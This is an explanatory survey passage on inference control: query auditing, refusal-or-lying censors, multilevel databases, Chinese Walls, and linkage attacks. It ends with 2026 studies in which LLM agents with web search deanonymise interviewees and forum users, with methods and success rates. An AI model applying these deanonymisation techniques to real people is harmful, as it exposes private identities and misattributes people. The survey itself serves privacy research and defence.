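In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing, in which the auditor decides whether to refuse a new query by looking at that query and the earlier queries and answers, without using the true answer to the new query. The user has the same information and can predict each refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the data.

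The auditor checks whether *any* data consistent with the earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. After max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = 5, such data exist for max(*x*₁, *x*₂), so the auditor always refuses that query, even if *x*₁ is 5 and the true answer would have been harmless. How much this loss of harmless answers matters depends on the kind of query. Chin and Özsoyoğlu's auditor for sums refuses no extra queries, because its decisions already depend only on who is in each query set. For counts of yes/no data, a strict version would refuse every query from the start, since any count might be zero or everybody.

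Later designs are less severe. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) develops auditors for maxima and minima, some of which judge partial disclosure by probability. It also finds that sum queries on a large database may need few refusals. This fits the algebra, because totals over large random groups rarely isolate one person until the user has nearly as many totals as there are records. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a method for query histories that mix sums with maxima, minima and deviations.

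### Refusing or lying

Much of the data that agents handle consists of facts about individuals rather than totals. Controlled query evaluation applies the same idea to these facts. The owner lists the secrets, and the system keeps a log of what it assumes the user believes, starting with some outside knowledge. Before each answer, a program called the censor checks whether the log plus the answer would imply a secret.

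In *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution*, Biskup (2016) gives the example of a patient, Lisa, whose health record shows a broken arm and a broken leg. The user knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. The owner doesn't mind if the user learns either consequence but wants to keep the combination secret. The user asks about the arm, and the censor lets the system answer yes. The user then asks about the leg, and a truthful yes would reveal that Lisa has both a low workload and high costs.

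The system can refuse, but to keep a refusal from meaning "yes", the censor has to check both possible answers and refuse if either would reveal a secret, whichever is true. It would refuse even if Lisa's leg were fine and a truthful "no" would do no harm. Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, show that when data is missing, even "I don't know" can be dangerous, because if the system always admitted ignorance, a refusal would mean that it had an answer. Their censor needs three additional grounds for refusal, and they proved that fewer would not be enough.

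Or the system can lie and reply that Lisa's leg isn't broken. The user then has no refusal to interpret, but the lies have to stay consistent. Suppose a job applicant has either cancer or AIDS, both diagnoses are secret, and the user has learned that it is one of the two. If the user asks about each, the system must deny both, which contradicts what the user already knows. A system that only lies must therefore keep the user from learning any such either-or combination of secrets.

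Biskup and Piero Bonatti combined the two methods. When the true answer would reveal a secret, the system lies, unless the false answer would also point to a secret, in which case it refuses. It lies when asked about Lisa's leg but refuses to say whether the applicant has cancer, because a false "no" would point to AIDS. The system no longer has to protect the either-or statement, so it can answer more questions truthfully.

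Biskup states the same guarantee for all three methods. Whatever the user asks, the same replies could have come from another possible database in which the secret is false. This is about as much as one could want from a refusal, but it depends on whether the owner has correctly recorded the user's outside knowledge. The censor also has to do logical proofs while the user waits, and Biskup reports that standard theorem provers slow the system down. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes an extension to richer protection rules.

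Lying seems unsuitable when agents act on the answers they receive. Biskup and Weibert favour refusal in hospitals because doctors need reliable information to choose medication. At the bank, if agent C lied about the 10:30 appointment, Ruth Osei would be sitting at the mortgage desk.

### Two agents, two histories

Every control so far, except the size rule, depends on the auditor having a complete record of what the user has already learned from the data. Suppose Lisa's employer has two agents with access to her record. One plans shifts and answers questions about her arm, and the other handles insurance and answers questions about her leg. Both run the refusal censor with the same list of secrets and the same assumptions about outside knowledge, but each keeps its own log.

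A manager asks the planning agent whether Lisa's arm is broken. Its log is empty and neither answer would reveal the combination, so the agent answers yes. The manager then asks the insurance agent whether Lisa's leg is broken. Its log is empty too, so it also answers yes. The manager now knows about both injuries, which is the combination both agents were supposed to protect.

Both censors worked correctly, and Biskup's guarantee still holds for each agent separately. The planning agent would have given the same reply for a record with a broken arm and a healthy leg, and the insurance agent would have given the same reply for one with a healthy arm and a broken leg. But no record in which the secret is false fits both replies. Better reasoning by either agent would not help, because neither has the information it would need.

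### Whose history should count?

The least restrictive remedy is to keep one log per querier that all the agents check and update. The manager then gets the first answer but not the second, and people who ask only one of the questions still get an answer. Every query must pass through a single checkpoint, which has to handle two questions that arrive at the same moment. The log is also sensitive because it lists what each person has found out.

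A shared log, like any per-account limit, fails if the manager has a second account or a colleague who will ask about the leg. This is partly why Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing would suit real applications.

The cautious alternative is to treat all queriers as one coalition with a single history, so that they gain nothing by pooling their answers. But this leaves fewer useful answers to give. Once the shift planner knows about Lisa's arm, the insurance clerk can't find out about her leg, even if the two have never spoken. For a payroll of 100 people whose salaries don't change, the auditor can release at most 99 independent totals. Forty branch assistants with separate histories could each get up to 99, but with a common history they have to share 99, an average of fewer than 2.5 each, and the first assistant to ask can use them all.

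A common history also means that users can no longer predict refusals under simulatable auditing, because they don't know what their colleagues have asked. Someone whose first query, max(*x*₁, *x*₂), is refused can guess that a colleague has been asking about a larger group. The salaries stay safe, since even someone with the entire history couldn't work them out.

An owner could settle for something in between, such as one history per department, but that is a bet on who talks to whom.

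A system can also avoid keeping histories by deciding in advance what everybody may know. Biskup describes running the censor once through every possible question and publishing the resulting view. All the agents can then answer from the same copy, so pooling their answers reveals nothing beyond it. But the owner has to make one choice for everyone, and if the censor works by refusal, Lisa's published record can include her arm or her leg but not both.

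The equivalent for statistics is partitioning, which Adam and Wortmann also assess. The owner sorts people into fixed groups, none with exactly one member, and the database refuses any query that would split a group. Every answer is then a sum of whole groups, so no coalition can isolate part of a group by adding and subtracting answers (although in a group of two, each member can work out the other's value). When the records are spread thinly over many categories, merging them into groups can destroy more than half of the information. The groups also have to change when people join or leave. If a new employee joins a group between two queries for its total salary, anyone who knows the date can subtract the earlier total from the later one to get that employee's salary.

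## Can a combination of harmless facts be classified and policed?

A published view fixes in advance what everybody may know. Military databases do this separately for each class of reader. In these multilevel databases, every piece of data has a label, usually Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and every user has a clearance on the same scale and can read anything labelled at or below it. The inference problem is that users might work out data above their clearance from data they are allowed to read.

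Enforcing the labels perfectly doesn't solve this. In a paper from a 1991 workshop, published in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993), Sushil Jajodia points out that a system can meet the US Defense Department's strictest standard, A1, and still allow inferences that its security policy forbids, because the standard only covers who reads which record.

Refusals can disclose secrets here too. Suppose a user with a low clearance adds a mission under a number that already belongs to a secret one. An error message would reveal that the secret mission exists, so some databases accept the new record and store both. The workshop summary describes an Air Force transport system that used this method for cover stories. Users with low clearances would see a false destination for a mission, while those with high clearances would see the true one.

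An owner could also label everything at the highest level and clear every user to read it. Ashby and colleagues observe that this eliminates the inference problem, but only by giving people clearances they shouldn't have.

### Three kinds of inference channel

An inference channel is a route from low data to a high fact. In the same volume, Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI divide channels into three kinds by how much the reader must add. A deductive channel is a complete proof of the high fact from low data. An abductive channel is a proof with a gap that the reader can fill with a plausible assumption. A probabilistic channel supports only a guess, as with the two desks booked for 10:30.

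Their main example is a payroll in which names and salaries are unclassified but the match between them is secret. One table lists employees by number, another lists salaries under different record numbers, and a secret table links the two sets of numbers. A reader without clearance can see every name and salary but can't match them. Then somebody adds each employee's start date to the salary table. A start date isn't sensitive, but colleagues often know when a person joined. If only one person started on a given day, anyone who knows who it was can find that person's salary.

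This channel is abductive. The unclassified tables don't connect names with start dates, so the proof works only if the reader already knows an employee's start date. Once somebody notices the problem, it is easy to fix by moving the start date to the employee table.

Garvey and colleagues proposed finding such gaps with a theorem prover that works backwards from each secret. It assigns a weight to every reasoning step and every assumption, and a proof with a low total weight indicates a dangerous channel. If assumptions have infinite weight, only deductive channels remain. Setting the weights is difficult because somebody has to estimate how likely a reader is to know each missing fact.

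Their example of the probabilistic kind is a flight with a secret destination. The aircraft's range, payload and departure airfield narrow the possible destinations, and data on which airports can handle that type of aircraft narrow them further. An owner may reasonably tolerate some inference of this kind. Jajodia gives the example of the fuel a plane needs, which is also a clue to its destination. If many destinations need the same amount, it may be better to accept the risk than to clear everyone who fuels planes to the Secret level.

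### When rank fixes salary

A functional dependency is a rule that the value in one column determines the value in another. Suppose our bank pays everyone of the same rank the same salary and wants to keep each named employee's salary secret. One permitted query lists names with ranks, and another lists ranks with salaries. If the first shows that Marta Vogel is a cashier and the second shows that cashiers earn 52,000, the reader can work out her salary without assuming anything, so the channel is deductive.

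The bank can look for this channel when it designs the database. Names connect to salaries by a direct route, which is secret, and by a route through rank, which is unclassified. A design tool can search the table definitions for pairs of routes whose labels differ in this way. According to Ashby and colleagues, SRI built a prototype, DISSECT, that did this and could automatically raise labels to close the channels it found. Here it could raise the label on either the list of ranks or the pay scale. Su and Özsoyoğlu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, proved that closing all such channels with the least loss of information is NP-complete. Raising a label may also be pointless if the information is already public.

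The table definitions can also be misleading. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that two vice-presidents may earn different salaries while everyone in a junior job, such as cashier, earns the same. Rank then doesn't determine salary in general, so a tool that checks only for general rules will find no problem, but a reader can still infer a cashier's pay from their rank.

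The alternative is to check at query time, using the actual data and the user's past queries. The bank could then leave both lists unclassified and refuse whichever one a user asks for second. According to Xue Ying Chen (2005) in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, changes at design time often over-classify data, while checks at query time keep more of it available but take a lot of computation. Checks at query time also depend on the query history, which raises the problems of multiple accounts and colluding users.

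### Labelling the link

When the secret is a data association, the standard solution, as in the payroll example, is to leave the two harmless items readable, move the link between them into a separate table, and label only that table at the higher level.

At the bank, agent B's table links Ruth Osei's name to the debt counselling desk. If the bank labels this table "restricted", it can leave A's customer list and C's desk plan open to all staff. Agent B can still send each customer a reminder, but it must refuse to tell a receptionist when customer 4472 is due. But the call centre then can't look up the time for a customer who has forgotten it, unless it is also cleared to see the table.

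This improves on judging each answer separately, but the appointment time has the same weakness as the start date, because somebody who sees Osei arrive at 10:30 can look up the desk in C's open table. The two harmless lists can also reveal the link by accident. A paper by Yazun Al-Eifan and T. Y. Lin in Burns's volume cites Lunt's warning that a reader can match the employee and salary records line by line if they are stored in the same order.

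An owner with more tables may have to break several dangerous combinations at once. Ashby and colleagues report an example of Lin's in which four sets of items are each sensitive when complete: {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. Raising the labels of A and F is enough to break all four, because every set contains at least one of them, and the other eight items stay open. An owner of many agents could use the same calculation to decide which few need restricted access, provided somebody has listed the dangerous sets.

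### When the secret is the quantity

Cardinal aggregation is harder to control because there is no specific link between facts to restrict. For example, no single entry in the intelligence agency's telephone book makes the whole book secret.

It is often unclear what such a rule protects. Ashby and colleagues ask whether the rule on the telephone book is meant to hide the agency's total size, the size of each department, or the names of people with special skills. Each answer would suggest a different limit. An Army troop list raises the same problem. Information about each unit is unclassified, but the full list would show the Army's capacity to fight. Withholding the combat units would not be enough, because somebody could estimate the same capacity from the communications units that support them.

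The network example has a clearer purpose. A report that one circuit is down helps an attacker very little, but a list of all the circuits that are down may show that the whole network temporarily depends on a single remaining connection.

In practice, owners often set an arbitrary limit on the number of records. According to Burns's volume, Victoria Ashby told the 1991 workshop that she had found classification guides for some Army systems under which more than five records were secret and fewer were unclassified. A user could evidently collect more than five by making two requests that each stayed below the limit.

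A better system counts what each user has already received. Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed one that keeps a list of the records themselves, so that asking for the same telephone number twice doesn't count twice. It also detects when different queries describe the same people. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, records obtained by asking for the division's staff must count toward the limit on the building's. A simpler method divides the data into blocks. If more than 300 of 1,000 records would be sensitive, the owner makes ten blocks of 100 and gives each user three. But some users will need a record in a block they can't open, and two users with no blocks in common can combine theirs to get 600 records.

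According to Ashby and colleagues, Catherine Meadows considered such policies fundamentally unsound. One argument for this view is that if every item is available to people without clearance, they can collect the items themselves, and classifying the complete set does not stop them. A consistent policy would either protect the individual items or treat the collection as public.

The argument for these policies is that people need some of the information to do their work. A telephone operator can't treat every extension as a secret, and engineers can't repair a circuit if they can't be told it is broken. Ashby and colleagues describe the policies as compromises between secrecy and the need to work with outsiders. For example, a caller who knows an employee's name can get that employee's number from the operator but can't get the whole phone book.

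Meadows seems right about the logic, but a rule that only slows a collector down can still be worth having. Its value depends on how much work collecting takes. An operator might notice a caller who asks for four hundred numbers but miss four hundred agents that each ask for one.

### The Chinese Wall

Financial firms have a related problem that labels alone don't solve. An analyst may start by advising either of two competing oil companies, but after seeing one company's confidential plans, the analyst must not advise the other. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalizes this practice in a model where access depends on what the user has already seen.

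The firm groups its files by company and then groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. Suppose it holds files on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. The two oil companies form one class and the bank another. A new analyst has seen no files, so she can open any of them. If she opens one on Oil Company A, she can no longer open Oil Company B's files, but she can still open Bank A's because the bank is in another class. If she had started with Oil Company B, she would be unable to open Oil Company A's files instead.

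The system keeps a grid with a row for each user and a column for each file, and marks each file a user opens. It lets a user open a new file only if the user has already opened a file on the same company or has opened nothing in that company's conflict class, so nobody can see files on more than one company in any class. A firm that covers five competing car makers therefore needs at least five analysts. Five may not be enough, because if all of them have opened Oil Company A's files for other work, none can open Oil Company B's.

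Restricting what each analyst can read isn't enough. Suppose one analyst can read Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into the bank's files, the second can read about both oil companies. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's files only if the user can't read confidential data about any other company. They make an exception for "sanitized" data, which anyone may read because the companies are disguised. They assume that the disguise works and set aside the problem of inference, but the attacks on Diffix suggest that this assumption is optimistic.

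Ashby and colleagues note that the Chinese Wall isn't strictly an aggregation policy, because neither company's data become more sensitive when combined. The firm worries about one person having both. But the same mechanism could be used to prevent aggregation. If the bank put its three tables into one conflict class, no querier could combine them. This would be stricter than necessary, since any two of the tables are harmless to someone with no outside knowledge. A better rule would let each querier open any two tables but not the third.

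### Several agents, one client

Suppose the analyst delegates her reading to two agents. One opens Oil Company A's files, the other opens Oil Company B's, and both report to her. If the system keeps a separate row in the grid for each agent, neither agent breaks the rule, but the analyst learns about both companies.

Brewer and Nash anticipated a version of this when they insisted that the history belongs to the human user and not to each combination of user and program. Otherwise, anyone could get around the wall by opening the second company's files with a different program. For agents, this means keeping one history for each client (the person or organisation the agents work for), like the shared log that would have protected Lisa's record.

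The writing rule would be too strict if it applied to the analyst herself, however. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, shows that once she had read about two companies, even in unrelated industries, she could no longer write anything. Sandhu therefore treats people and running programs differently. The analyst may work for both Bank A and Oil Company A, but each program she runs can read and write only one company's files. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, instead relaxes the rule and adds new walls as information moves between companies.

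Sandhu's division suits agents well. The client's history determines which companies her agents may read about, and each agent gets one company's files. If she needs a summary that covers the bank and the oil company, the agent that writes it has seen both, so its output should go to her, not back into either company's files. Enforcing this requires labels that stay with the data as agents process it.

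In Sandhu's model, each running program acts for exactly one person in one role, so an agent that serves several clients needs more care. If it remembers Oil Company A's plans from one client's task and then starts work for Oil Company B, it has the same conflict of interest as an analyst who works for both, even if neither client did anything wrong. To avoid this, it would have to start each client's work with an empty memory.

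Sandhu also argues that computer controls can stop a program from leaking data without its user's knowledge, though they can't stop two dishonest consultants from telephoning each other. He had deliberately infected software in mind, but an agent that put a bank's figures into an oil report because they seemed relevant would do the same damage, and the same controls would apply.

### Estimating who collaborates

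Keeping a separate query history for each client doesn't help when clients share what they learn, but with one common history for all clients, the system refuses too many queries. Chen and Chu (2008), in *Protection of Database Security via Collaborative Inference Detection*, developed a method between these two that estimates how much users are likely to share.

Their system starts with one user. It models how the attributes depend on each other, including relationships that the table definitions don't show, traces the routes from each attribute to the sensitive ones, and then fills in the actual data. In an earlier version, Chen and Chu converted the result into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of the others. When a query arrives, the system adds the answer to what the user has already received and calculates how likely the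 user would be to infer a secret. It refuses the query if that probability is above a limit set by the owner.

When there are several users, Chen and Chu combine their query histories and weight them by a collaboration level, which can differ from task to task. Suppose a manager at the bank knows from agents A and B that Osei has the 10:30 appointment, and a colleague asks agent C which desk the 10:30 appointment is at. In a simplified version of the method, where the bank's limit is 50%, agent C refuses if the bank thinks there is a 60% chance that the two will share their answers, and answers if it thinks the chance is 30%.

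Their experiments found that how much collaborators can achieve depends on the authority of the person supplying the information, how accurately it passes between them, and whether they are honest with each other. All three factors can reduce what a group of people learns. Agents that copy database answers into a shared file lose much less information, so their collaboration level should probably be close to 1. At exactly 1, the method treats them as one user with a common history. The estimate is therefore most useful for people or for agents whose owners are known to keep them apart.

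A detector that sees only its own database's queries can also miss an inference when the same person queries several databases. The two agents that answered questions about Lisa had the same limitation. *Towards an inference detection system against multi-database attacks* addresses this problem and reviews earlier detectors, some of which refuse a dangerous query while others can return a false answer.

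### The limits of any checker

Bhavani Thuraisingham, then at the research organisation MITRE, proved in 1990 that the general problem of finding inference channels is undecidable. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every multilevel database and every set of reasoning rules, whether users can infer something above their clearance.

Garvey and colleagues explain that if the rules only connect individual facts, a program can always decide whether a deductive channel exists, though it may take a very long time. This is no longer true if the rules can include statements about all objects of some kind, such as "all birds can fly". A program that searches for a proof will eventually find one if it exists. If none exists, the search may never end, and the owner can't tell whether the program is about to find a channel or will run forever.

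This matters less for an ordinary bank than it sounds, because the bank's tables are finite and a program can easily check every way of joining three of them. The more serious problem is that the bank doesn't know what else the reader knows.

Donald Marks found a partial solution to this, which Ashby and colleagues describe. The owner compares the start and end points of the reader's reasoning in the data, without following the steps between them. If every customer with a certain postcode is in debt counselling, some chain of reasoning might lead from one to the other, so the owner should treat the postcode as dangerous. If even one customer with that postcode isn't in counselling, no valid reasoning from the postcode alone can establish with certainty that another customer is. The check will raise false alarms over coincidences, and it doesn't protect against a good guess or a reader who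 knows more about the particular customer.

### What the law does with combinations

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows US officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that association itself meets the standard for classification. This rule fits data association well. To classify a telephone book, officials would have to identify what the whole book reveals, which is the question Ashby and colleagues asked.

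Courts have been less demanding when agencies want to withhold harmless-looking documents from the public. Under the "mosaic theory", an agency can argue that an adversary might combine a document with others to learn something damaging. In 2003 a federal appeals court allowed the Justice Department to withhold the names of people detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because terrorist groups could use a complete list to learn how the investigation was going. In a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, David Pozen criticised the growing use of such arguments and the courts' deference to them. A speculative mosaic claim is nearly impossible to disprove, because the agency doesn't have to show the other pieces or who holds them. Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely.

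Pozen's objection applies to any owner who withholds data because of what somebody might combine it with. Almost any fact could reveal something when combined with the right others. An owner who can name the secret and explain how the data would expose it has a much better reason to refuse than one who can only say that the data might expose something.

European data protection law addresses the problem by protecting the people the data describes. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The declarations, parts of which appeared online, could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader can often infer a person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data under the General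 Data Protection Regulation, which restricts this far more tightly than the processing of ordinary personal data.

The ruling means that an organisation can't treat a field as ordinary just because the sensitive fact isn't written in it. But it doesn't make every harmful inference legally sensitive. The regulation's special categories include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not debt. Osei's appointment is still personal data, which the bank has to protect. If the 10:30 desk were for customers with a serious illness, the stricter rules could apply to her appointment, even though her health isn't in any of the three tables.

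## How much does a language model's general knowledge widen what can be inferred?

Many early inference controls relied on the closed-world assumption that people draw inferences only from information inside the database. This makes the problem manageable, because a program can search a finite set of tables for ways to infer a secret.

The assumption leaves out the last four kinds of material on Ashby and colleagues' list. People in the business know what the data mean even where the database doesn't record it. Bank staff may know, for instance, that customer numbers above 9000 belong to people who have missed a payment. Specialists know their field, including which qualification a debt adviser needs. Common knowledge includes the news that a local factory has closed, and it is common sense that somebody who sees a debt adviser three weeks running probably has debts. A language model has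 much of this knowledge, but not the bank's private conventions.

The closed-world assumption was in trouble long before language models, however, because outsiders could also get facts about particular people from other datasets.

### Linking hospital records to voters

In a linkage attack, somebody matches records without names to a list with names, using details that appear in both. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a famous example. Most US states collected records of hospital stays, and many shared them without names but with details such as postcode, date of birth and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. It gave the same three details beside each voter's name and address, so anyone with both files could attach names to diagnoses. Cambridge had 54,805 voters, but its five postcodes, two sexes and 100 years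 of birth dates made 365,000 possible combinations.

From 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that these three details probably single out 87% of the US population. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He couldn't explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method. He describes his own method in full, so his figures are safer to use. They also suggest that giving less precise birth dates is a defence, since the 63% drops to 4.2% with only the month and year of birth and to 0.2% with the year alone.

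### k-anonymity and the second hospital

k-anonymity turns this defence into a rule. The publisher picks out the details an outsider might know, called quasi-identifiers, and makes them coarser until every record shares its combination with at least *k* − 1 others. The sensitive column, such as the diagnosis, stays exact. If *k* is 4, somebody who knows Alice's age and postcode can narrow her down to a group of four or more records but can't tell which is hers.

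The rule considers one release at a time. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, imagined two hospitals in the same city that publish their records separately, one with *k* = 4 and the other with *k* = 6. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in postcode 13012 and has recently been to both. These are the conditions of the patients in her group at each hospital:

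| Hospital 1 (postcode 130xx, under 30) | Hospital 2 (postcode 130xx, under 35) |
|---|---|
| AIDS | AIDS |
| Heart disease | Tuberculosis |
| Viral infection | Tuberculosis |
| Viral infection | Flu |
| | Cancer |
| | Cancer |

Only AIDS appears in both columns. If Alice went to both hospitals for the same condition, her employer now knows she has AIDS. Both hospitals followed the rule, and neither could have seen the problem without the other's table. The bank's agents would have the same weakness if each answered a vague question with a list of five possible customers and only Ruth Osei was on both lists.

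Ganta and colleagues used two census datasets to measure how much an attacker could learn by comparing anonymised releases, with occupation as the secret. From each dataset they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and they anonymised the samples separately. With *k* = 5, comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the people in both samples for one dataset and about 60% for the other. It narrowed the occupation to four or fewer candidates for more than 60% and about 95%, respectively. These figures assume that the attacker can tell which group a person belongs to. For one anonymisation method, a simple guess got this right about 70% of the time.

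Larger groups leak less information but make the data less precise. Ganta and colleagues also tested two stricter rules, one requiring variety among the sensitive values in each group and the other requiring each group to resemble the whole table. Both still allowed leaks, and in one dataset they raised the average group size from 45 people to about 450 and 1,300 respectively, which leaves much less detail for researchers to study.

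### Netflix

k-anonymity also requires the publisher to decide in advance which details an outsider could know. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, attacked a dataset where this is impossible. In 2006 Netflix had published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. No column identifies anyone by itself, since hundreds of people may have rated the same film. But a subscriber's colleague may know three films she has seen, and her sister may know three others, so each of them could recognise her record by different details.

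The attack scores every record against the few ratings the attacker knows. It gives more weight to films that few people have rated and declares a match only if the best record scores well above the next. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records. Narayanan and Shmatikov also used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

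This still took specialists. They had to design the scoring rule, and it worked only because the data were already in neat columns.

### Names from ordinary text

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer attributes such as a person's location, occupation and income from ordinary online text, without data arranged in columns. For example, someone who complains about a particular tram line reveals roughly where they live to anyone who knows the city. The model supplies the general fact that connects the clue to the conclusion, which the closed-world assumption leaves out. The studies of 2026 went beyond inferring attributes and identified people.

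In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI had conducted about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found that 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists discussed published work. Agents with web search linked six of the 24 to specific publications. Most papers have several authors, but some of the six publications were theses, which have only one. The model's confidence was just as high in a seventh case, but Li didn't count it because the project was probably still under review. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

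In several of these interviews, the scientist revealed little at first, and the AI interviewer's follow-up questions drew out details that identified the scientist only when combined. Some participants had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the transcripts and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026 it had clarified the dataset's description but done nothing else.

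Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the people behind 33 of the same interviews and behind a set of online accounts. For ethical reasons, they chose accounts whose owners had already revealed who they were. They then removed the names and links and tested whether an agent could identify the owners again. This cost $1 to $4 per profile.

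| Sample | People | Correctly named | Wrongly named | No name given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| Users of Hacker News, a technology forum | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Reddit users asking for career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 |

(The published counts for Hacker News add up to 337.)

The 67% success rate on Hacker News almost certainly overstates the danger to somebody who is trying to hide. These users had linked to their professional profiles from their accounts, and they probably wrote more freely about their work than a person with a secret would. Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches for the scientists themselves, so the nine identifications are not certain. About one in ten of the names given for Hacker News users was wrong, and more than one in four for the Reddit academics, so an employer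 who acted on such results would accuse innocent people.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave an agent 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006, chosen because they were rich in clues. The agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public records. They also gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with the direct identifiers masked, and it identified one person. For most of the other conversations, it could only narrow the author down to a broad group. The people whom agents identified had generally left a trail under their own names, such as publications, business records or a career history. Many bank customers have no such trail, and a model's general knowledge can't make up for that.

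### Better reasoning or cheaper search?

When an agent searches the web and weighs the results in one run, researchers can't tell which step accounts for the outcome. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without the web. They took 987 profiles from LinkedIn, a professional network, and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A language model first summarised each person's text. Software then turned the summaries into vectors, as in retrieval-augmented generation, and ranked the accounts by their similarity to each profile. Models then compared the most likely accounts with the profile and either chose one or abstained.

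The table gives the share of people found, depending on how many wrong matches the attacker will accept:

| Method | 1 match in 10 wrong | 1 match in 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix attack, adapted to careers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Reasoning roughly doubles the number of people a careless attacker can identify and multiplies it by ten for a careful one. Search is good at finding people who resemble the target, but it can't reliably tell the target from someone with a similar career. The Netflix attack is an imperfect comparison because it was designed for film ratings. Here it also relied on a language model to extract skills and employers from the forum posts.

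Ko and colleagues tested reasoning on the original Netflix data, using pools of 1,000 subscribers and again without web access. They gave two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, plain instructions to compare films, ratings and dates instead of the older scoring rule designed by specialists. With four or more known ratings, some of them slightly wrong, both models and the scoring rule identified over 90% of the subscribers. In the hardest case, with only two known ratings, GPT-5 identified 79.2%, clearly more than the scoring rule, which identified 56.0% or 60.2% depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 identified 53.3%. These figures don't count wrong answers, though, and the scoring rule is designed to give no answer when two records score almost the same.

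Lermen and colleagues argue that models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the real change is the lower cost. An investigation that might take a person hours now takes minutes and a few dollars, so an attacker can afford to try it on everybody. Some of the apparent reasoning could be memory, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in the training data. Lermen and colleagues doubt that memory explains the results, because letting the model reason for longer improved them substantially in the strictest tests.

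When matching takes little effort, small disclosures also add up, as in cardinal aggregation. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two accounts each, then tried to match the accounts using only what people had said about films. When they accepted one wrong match in ten, the attack matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned a single film in both halves, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Adding more accounts to the pool protected people less than one might expect. In the LinkedIn experiment, with the same tolerance for errors, the attack found 68.3% of people among 1,000 accounts and 55.2% among 89,000, which is often more than the number of customers on a bank's list.

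### Which inferences do people accept?

People don't object to every inference an assistant makes about them, and an assistant that made none would be tiresome to work with. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their past conversations and collected ratings for 215 inferences. Participants were more curious than upset, and rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

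Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising. Participants often objected less to the information the system had than to how it could have obtained it. Others disliked being described wrongly. For example, one participant pasted in a job description, and the system treated it as a description of that participant.

People's comfort varied most by recipient. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used an inference to improve its answers, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. Each recipient was also paired with only one purpose, so we can't tell from the scores whether people objected to the recipient or the purpose. But the low score for outside tools is a difficulty for language agents, which depend on them.

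A list of sensitive topics would not capture these preferences. Ruth Osei may expect her debt adviser to work out how serious her situation is and be appalled if the call centre does the same. She also can't object in advance to an inference she doesn't know is possible.

### Controls that need a list

Biskup's censor, SRI's theorem prover and k-anonymity all work only if the owner has correctly listed what the querier may know. In the past, an owner could leave out specialist knowledge on the grounds that few users had it or would bother to apply it. That is now hard to justify, because for a few dollars anyone can use a model that has much of this knowledge. The list has to include at least whatever a current model with web search could work out, which nobody can write down in full.

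Such a list also goes out of date. Li notes that more of the interviews may become identifiable as the scientists publish their papers and as models improve. A data owner who answers queries can revise the list before the next answer, but can't take back earlier answers or a published dataset.

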